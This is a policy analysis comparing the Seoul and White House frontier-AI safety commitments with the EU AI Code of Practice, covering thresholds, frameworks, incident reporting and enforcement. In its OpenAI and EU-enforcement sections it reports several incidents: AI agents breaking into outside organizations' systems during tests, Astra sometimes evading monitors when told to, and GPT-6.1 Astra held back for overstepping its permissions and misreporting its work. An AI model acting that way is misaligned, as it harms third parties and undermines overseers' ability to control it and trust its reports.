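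Some companies may not follow best practices, though. Ten signatories, including Mistral, xAI and Zhipu, never joined the White House pledge, so the list was new to them. Some of them still did not do everything on it after signing. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its own framework to share evaluation results.

### The promise not to develop or deploy

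Paragraph IV contains three increasingly strict promises. Companies will set out the processes "they intend to follow" when a model's risks reach a threshold. Those processes will let them continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". In the extreme, they will not develop or deploy the model at all "if mitigations cannot be applied" to keep the risks below the thresholds.

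Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that can break into 50 of 100 test systems, and its new model breaks into 60. The company could do any of the following:

- add safeguards, conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, and release the model
- raise the threshold to 70, publish its reasons, and release the model
- continue training because it expects to find a safeguard that works
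- conclude that no safeguard will work, and stop

All four are consistent with the text, but only the last leaves the company without its product. The company must stop if safeguards "cannot" keep the risk down, which is much harder to establish than that they don't do so yet.

The table gives the last promise a 1 for obligation because somebody has to decide whether safeguards can work, and the preceding sentence leaves the assessment to the company. A strict coder could give it a 2, since the promise itself does not mention the company's judgment.

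The wording is also awkward for capability thresholds, the most common kind, which METR counts in nine of the twelve published frameworks. A filter may stop customers from using a model's hacking skills, but the model still has them, so it remains above the threshold whatever safeguards the company adds. Each company therefore has to decide what it means for risk to be "below" such a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is a matter of judgment.

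In the UK government's announcement, METR founder Beth Barnes welcomed the pledge because companies had agreed to set "red lines". Each company sets its own red lines, however. According to a note at the end of the Seoul text, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the note does not specify that outsiders should be able to do this.

Paragraph IV scores 1 for effective cost because companies set their own triggers; otherwise it would score 3. The range extends to 2 because a company that sets a serious threshold could face a real delay.

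### Changing the plan and keeping it private

The commitments allow signatories' approaches to "evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly, but set no deadline for doing so. This clause applies to everything "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", even the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds. It excludes only the three broad outcomes, such as managing risks "effectively".

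xAI's framework shows how much this permits. An early draft contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests when it was released in July 2025, and the final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds, but the final document describes them as ones the company "may utilize".

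Other companies have also loosened their terms. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause near danger thresholds. Several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, but Anthropic's change, at least, is plain from its own text.

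A company that publicly explains such a change has done what the clause requires, even if the new promise is much weaker. However, Stelling and colleagues found cases where companies weakened their commitments without clear justification. An explanation is easy to write and its absence is easy to notice, so this requirement is one of the few parts of the pledge that outsiders can enforce through public embarrassment alone.

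In paragraph VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, with two exceptions. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The first exception is sensible because it lets companies withhold material such as working attack code. The second lets each company weigh its own secrets against the public's interest in knowing them, without outside review.

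A company that cut its safety testing from eight weeks to one could argue that publishing the change would reveal its development schedule to competitors, even though it would not help an attacker. The company "should" still share the details with trusted actors, including its home government, but only "as appropriate". Computer Weekly described the transparency commitment as limited for this reason when the pledge came out.

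Paragraph VIII is easier to keep than it sounds because the words "if at all" let a company comply by explaining that no outsiders take part in its risk assessments.

### Which signatories published a framework

Promising a framework required less new work from companies that already had one. The table combines two versions of METR's list, one from around the deadline and one from late 2025.

| Framework published | Signatories | Effective cost of the promise |
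|---|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 0 |
| Before joining in February 2025 | Magic | 0 |
| By about the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | 1 |
| Draft by about the deadline, final version in August 2025 | xAI | 1 |
| After the deadline | Nvidia, which joined only days before it | 1 |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | 1 |
| None on METR's list | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 1 |

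Magic's place in the table is an inference. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (September 2024) counted four companies with frameworks and another 13 that had promised one at Seoul. Those 13 are the 16 original signatories minus the three that already had frameworks, so the fourth company with a framework must not have been an original signatory. Magic is the only later signatory that fits.

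The same count is good evidence that the deadline changed what companies did. Four months after Seoul, none of the 13 companies had published a framework that met the rubric's definition. By about the deadline, seven had, if xAI's draft counts. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had published none by the time Stelling and colleagues finished their study. Some of the seven may also have been preparing for European regulation, but that would not explain why so many finished just before the Paris summit.

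The signatories' conduct looks better than this. Ten of the 16 original signatories had a framework or a draft by about the deadline, but three of those had needed to do nothing. Seven of the 13 that had work to do did it, which is the more useful figure for measuring what the pledge achieved.

The Midas Project found in February 2025 that ten of the 16 companies had not met every part of the promise. Six had no framework on METR's list, so at least four others, including Meta and xAI, had published frameworks that The Midas Project considered incomplete. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and six companies an F.

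The companies that published nothing seem to have suffered little for it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last of nine companies. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights, because customers can add their own safety controls. That may be fair, but it does not explain why Mistral promised a framework and did not publish one.

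For paragraph IV, the costs divide the signatories differently:

- The cost was close to 0 for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose frameworks already set conditions for halting.
- It was also close to 0 for a company such as Samsung, which is unlikely to build a model near a severe threshold.
- It could reach 2 for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which had the resources to build such models and had published no framework before Seoul.

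Stated conditions for halting remain incomplete. METR's December 2025 comparison implies that only six of the 20 signatories had frameworks with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development. The six were Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, while Magic had the reverse.

### How good the frameworks are

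Stelling and colleagues scored the content of the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, divided into four equally weighted groups. Scores for each criterion ran from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, and a firm promise scored higher than wording such as "may consider". They also calculated a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion.

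| Group | What it covers | Highest score | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and new risks, and working out how they could cause harm | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Stating how much risk is acceptable, and setting measurable thresholds | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
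| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, and what the public learns | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

The overall peer ceiling is 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent. A company could therefore improve a great deal by copying its peers, especially in governance. Copying would help less with risk analysis, because even the best existing answers are weak.

That weakness matters for paragraph IV because its effect depends on the thresholds. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several companies also measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any one company seeming to lower its own.

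All twelve also scored 10 percent or less on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had listed in advance. Seven scored 0 on internal audits, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0.

Companies that already had frameworks at the time of the Seoul summit either wrote better ones or improved them more. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI average 29 percent, while the eight companies that first published after signing average 16 percent. This gap does not show that the pledge itself produced weak frameworks, because the early companies had longer to revise theirs and two of them have the highest scores. But it suggests that a deadline can get a company to publish a framework without making demanding promises.

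Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice is good, so a company could earn points for a threshold that is too high to matter. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four groups and a second did the fourth. Two others reviewed the results, but there is no agreement rate between independent coders. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 percent. The paper discloses this, but it is a reason to treat G42's ranking with some caution.

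The benchmark is also stricter than the pledge. The Seoul text does not require a chief risk officer, for example, so a company without one has not broken its commitments. The low scores on thresholds are more relevant, since companies explicitly promised to set thresholds in paragraph II.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In 2026 OpenAI paused training, released a model with restrictions, and cancelled the release of another. These decisions are a rare chance to compare paragraph IV with a company's actions.

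OpenAI's framework rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if, for example, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. That July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI began to suspect that its next model, Astra, was Critical.

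| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | Restricted models that could run code or reach the internet, and paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and the need for stronger safeguards |
| August 7 | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| August 28 | Restarted its large paused training run | The new requirements were in place |
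| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra, with its advanced hacking abilities limited to selected testers | Its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk |
| September 28 | Cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not meet its standard for staying within its permissions and reporting on its work |

The August decisions fit paragraph IV well. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company acted on the possibility that Astra had crossed a threshold, and announced this the day after reaching that conclusion. The pledge would have let it wait for a firmer assessment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to the "great cost and delays" of the pauses, and estimates that monitoring takes extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of that used by the work it monitors.

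The September release also fits the wording, because OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. OpenAI had other defenses for the requests that Astra did not refuse, but its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. Another company might have waited after seeing the same results, and that decision would also have fit paragraph IV.

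The Hugging Face attack is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the pledge. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical and was not involved, so the models that broke in were all rated below Critical. The pause came after the harm and was not triggered by any threshold. Paragraph IV protects the public only from dangers that a company anticipates when it sets its thresholds.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra falls mostly outside paragraph IV. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for how it told users about its work (The Citizen, *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*). She did not say that its risks exceeded a threshold. Development did not stop either, since OpenAI may use the model as a base for further training (Origo, *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell,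 az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki*, 2026). OpenAI went beyond the pledge by holding back a model for a reason the pledge does not cover, but it did not invoke the extreme case in which a company abandons a model altogether.

### Whether the pledge caused any of it

OpenAI published four announcements about these decisions between August 7 and September 3. They refer repeatedly to its own Preparedness Framework and never mention the Seoul commitments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also described the slowdown as required by the framework. By itself, this is weak evidence that the commitments had no influence, because a company would naturally cite its own rules even if an outside promise had helped to keep them in place.

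The dates are stronger evidence. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, five months before Seoul, and METR found that the three frameworks of that period already contained conditions for halting. OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025, so the pledge could have influenced the current rules. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought OpenAI's pause commitments had weakened over time, which would be surprising if the pledge had been keeping them in place.

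OpenAI also had other reasons to act. Its agents had just attacked another company, which could bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. California's SB-53 exposed it to fines if it broke its own framework. Either reason would probably have been enough without a voluntary pledge from two years earlier.

The pledge could still have influenced OpenAI in ways that are not public. Someone inside the company may have argued that it could not abandon its thresholds after promising governments that it would have them. Minutes of the August meetings would help settle this, but OpenAI has no obligation to publish them. On the available evidence, the pauses were expensive, but the Seoul pledge accounts for almost none of that expense.

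Unlike OpenAI, Meta had no framework before Seoul. The one it published before the Paris summit commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk. If Meta ever stopped a model under that rule, there would be much stronger reason to credit the pledge than there is for OpenAI's pauses.

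## The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on the same scales

The White House and Seoul pledges leave companies to enforce their own promises. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers many of the same subjects. Companies also sign it voluntarily, but a regulator supervises the underlying legal duties and can fine them.

### A voluntary way to meet binding duties

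The Code describes one way for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the Code over nine months, with several rounds of comments from companies and civil society.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the EU AI Act describes as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the chapter's drafting expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the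 final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that signs the Code may rely on it to show compliance with the Act, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, will focus on whether the company follows the Code. A company that does not sign has to show compliance another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

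A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, but it would still have to meet the Act's requirements. Anthropic, by contrast, could narrow its promise to pause because no law required it to keep the original one.

The Code's provisions score 3 for obligation where they spell out a duty in the Act, while no provision of the two pledges scores above 2. But the AI Office enforces the Act, not the exact wording of the Code. For example, the Code requires signatories to check every six months who has access to their model weights. A signatory that stopped doing this would break its promise, but it could still argue that its security is adequate under the Act.

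### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

The chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory writes a safety framework and applies it before each release by identifying the risks, analyzing them, and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Every signatory has to consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
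- people losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories also undertake to secure their models, report serious incidents, and assign responsibility for risk within the company.

The chapter sets a reporting deadline, which was missing when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. A signatory gives the AI Office a full report on a model by the time it puts the model on the market. The office can allow up to 15 more business days if it believes the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report. Under these rules, Google would have owed the full report by March 25, 2025, or by April 15 with the extension.

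Under the Code, the public would have had no fixed date for seeing a framework. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The Seoul promise was firmer on timing because it set a date for publishing a framework.

Parts of the chapter are also hard to interpret. Commitment 8 requires companies to define who oversees, manages, monitors and checks their handling of risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that the measure defining these roles needs the most clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. European antitrust law also began with vague rules that officials clarified later. The Seoul promise of "sufficient resources" is at least as vague, but no institution is responsible for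 clarifying it.

### Four subjects in three documents

The table compares the Code with the nearest wording in the two pledges. Each profile lists precision, obligation, delegation, verifiability and effective cost, in that order. The same coder assigned all the scores.

| Subject | White House | Seoul | Code | An exception in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | None | "set out thresholds": 2-2-1-2-1 | Thresholds that "are measurable": 2-3-3-2-1 | Other criteria "if systemic risk tiers are not suitable" |
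| Outside evaluation | "independent domain experts": 2-2-1-1-1 | "independent third-party evaluators": 2-2-1-1-0 | "independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations": 2-3-3-3-2 | "a similarly safe or safer model" |
| Security of model weights | "insider threat detection program": 2-2-0-1-0 | "invest in cybersecurity": 1-2-0-1-0 | Encryption with "at least 256-bit security": 3-3-3-1-1 | Models "inferior to" one whose weights are public |
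| Incident reporting | Nearest is "establish or join a forum": 2-2-1-2-1 | Nearest is "work toward information sharing": 1-0-0-1-0 | "not later than five days" for a serious cyberattack: 3-3-3-1-1 | "save in exceptional circumstances" |

The Code scores 3 for delegation throughout because the AI Office can examine a company's conduct and require changes. The company can still release a model without waiting for the office's approval.

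The cost scores need a different baseline from the one for the pledges. Coders normally include legal duties in the baseline, which would make most of the Code cost nothing by definition. These scores instead use what a typical leading developer had documented before drafting began as the baseline, so they measure the Act and the Code together.

**Risk thresholds.** Signatories define thresholds, which the Code calls tiers, by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Astra has already reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level, for hacking, so the Code, read literally, requires OpenAI to define a tier above it.

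A model can cross a tier and still go ahead. Signatories "will only proceed" if they judge the risks acceptable, and each company writes its own criteria for that judgment. The Seoul promise has the same weakness. But signatories to the Code must justify their criteria, include a safety margin for errors in their tests, and show the AI Office their reasoning. A company that raised its threshold because its new model had crossed the old one would have to defend the change to a regulator that can run its own tests on the model.

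The exception in the table is narrow. A company may use criteria other than tiers, but not for any of the four compulsory risks.

**Outside evaluation.** The final text kept the requirement for outside evaluation, which the drafters had considered dropping, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Evaluators must be financially independent of the company, free from its control, and given enough time to do the work. The Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most risks. This is close to the invented promise that scores 2 for cost, in which a company gives outside teams a month with every finished model.

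Signatories can skip outside evaluation for a model that is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. This exception is sensible, since testing a cheaper, weaker version of an existing model for a month would reveal little. Signatories can also skip outside evaluation if they fail to find qualified evaluators "despite using early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days. A company could make its search more likely to fail by offering poor terms, but it would have to explain to the AI Office why nobody was suitable.

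Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, subject to confidentiality agreements. The Code also protects outside researchers who study models after release. If these researchers follow certain rules, a company cannot normally block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days or retaliate against them. Outside evaluation scores 3 for verifiability because of these terms.

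The White House standard for securing model weights was the protection a company gives its own most valuable secrets. The Code instead requires a company to say which attackers it is defending against. These must include insiders and a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, so a company has to plan for them only if it counts them among the other attackers it expects.

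The chapter lists specific measures, including a register of every copy of the weights, but a company may replace many of these measures with others that achieve the same purpose. Some demands also include qualifiers, such as the requirement that weights be "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate". The exemption for weaker models is easier to defend, because a thief has little reason to steal a model when anyone can download a better one.

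The verifiability score remains 1 because the AI Office mostly has to rely on the company's description of its security. Companies need regular outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate.

**Incident reporting.** Neither pledge requires companies to report incidents. The Code sets deadlines that depend on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | First report due after the company learns of its model's role |
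|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

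The deadline starts when the company learns of an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents can avoid being late. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organizations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The five days would have started only when Anthropic learned of those cases. The Code tells companies to watch for signs of incidents, such as media and police reports, but does not specify how often they should search their own records.

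### Who signed and who refused

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's list from September 2026 has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, besides xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A copy of the list from April 2026 had 28 names besides xAI. By September, eight of those were no longer listed, none of them a leading developer, and one company had joined.

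Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories are on the September list, and a ninth, xAI, is a partial signatory. The other eleven include Meta, Nvidia, Samsung and the three Chinese companies. Some of the eleven may have no model that the safety chapter covers, so their absence supports only weak conclusions.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, explained the company's refusal by saying that the Code created "legal uncertainties" and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). xAI criticised the chapters it rejected for "overreach", according to TechInformed.

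Refusing to sign the Code suggests that a company expects signing to cost more than not signing, but it has to pay to comply with the Act either way. Suppose one company could comply in its own way for $20 million, plus $5 million to explain its approach to the AI Office and answer extra questions. If following the Code would cost $30 million, the company saves $5 million by refusing. A second company would pay the same to follow the Code, but its own approach would cost $30 million plus the same $5 million, so it saves $5 million by signing. Neither decision shows how much more the companies spend than they did before the Act.

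Meta signed the White House and Seoul pledges, which have no penalties, but refused to sign the Code, which a regulator would use to judge its conduct. Downs and colleagues would expect this if enforcement makes companies more careful about what they promise. Another possible explanation is that Meta objected to the Code's copyright chapter, since neither pledge covers copyright. But Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. It may also have refused partly to put pressure on European lawmakers, and a company that wants weaker rules has reason to exaggerate their burden.

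xAI's choice is evidence in the other direction. It accepted the safety chapter, which suggests that it found those requirements bearable, or at least easier than proving compliance on its own.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now request documents, test models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies that ignore the Act's separate rules on labeling AI-generated content risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

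Fines of that size could affect a company's decision to release a model. For a provider with $20 billion in annual sales, a 3 percent fine from the AI Office would be $600 million, which is more than the $400 million cost of halting a model in the earlier example. But if the company thought it had only a one in ten chance of being fined, its expected loss would be $60 million, and it would still gain by releasing the model.

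The chance of a fine depends partly on how long the AI Office has to act. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would give the office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one to developers about safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

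All the companies answered the questions about safety, and the AI Office was still analyzing the replies in November (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' attacks. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed.

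Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Her account supports the verifiability score of 1, since a regulator cannot easily tell when a report is missing.

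Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover these attacks, because they happened during testing and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

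If the lawyers are right, signing the Code commits a company to something the Act does not require. Signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. The promise to report an attack during testing would then score 2 for obligation instead of 3, and a company could end it by withdrawing from the Code.

By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes a November open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged full enforcement. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check them. The chapter's lead drafters had made a similar point in 2025, when they recommended expanding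 the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

### New demands or existing practice

The chapter arguably mostly writes down what leading companies already did. The Code's cycle of testing, safeguards and reports resembles the frameworks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had before the Seoul summit. Signatories must meet the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, so a company already there may need to change little.

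Evidence from before the drafting shows that this was true of only a few companies. By the end of 2024, most White House signatories had published no evaluations of severe risks, and most had published nothing about how they secured model weights. Some may have done more than they published, but the Code also requires them to show that work to a regulator.

The Code's requirements for company governance had even less precedent. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated did not mention internal audits or a dedicated risk officer. The Code requires companies to assign responsibility for checking and monitoring how they manage risk. One accepted way to do this is to have an internal audit function and an executive who monitors risk without also running research or products.

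One company's use of a measure does not show that it is easy for others to adopt, or that the first company would have continued it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their promises depend on what competitors do, but the Safety and Security chapter has no general exception for a competitor's conduct. A company could try to write one into its criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office could reject it.

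For the three companies with the oldest frameworks, the safety chapter therefore mainly adds longer outside testing and a regulator who can object when they loosen their own rules. It adds more for xAI, whose own framework does not firmly commit it to using thresholds. By signing the chapter, xAI agreed to set measurable tiers, use them to decide whether to proceed, and send the AI Office a report on each new model the chapter covers.
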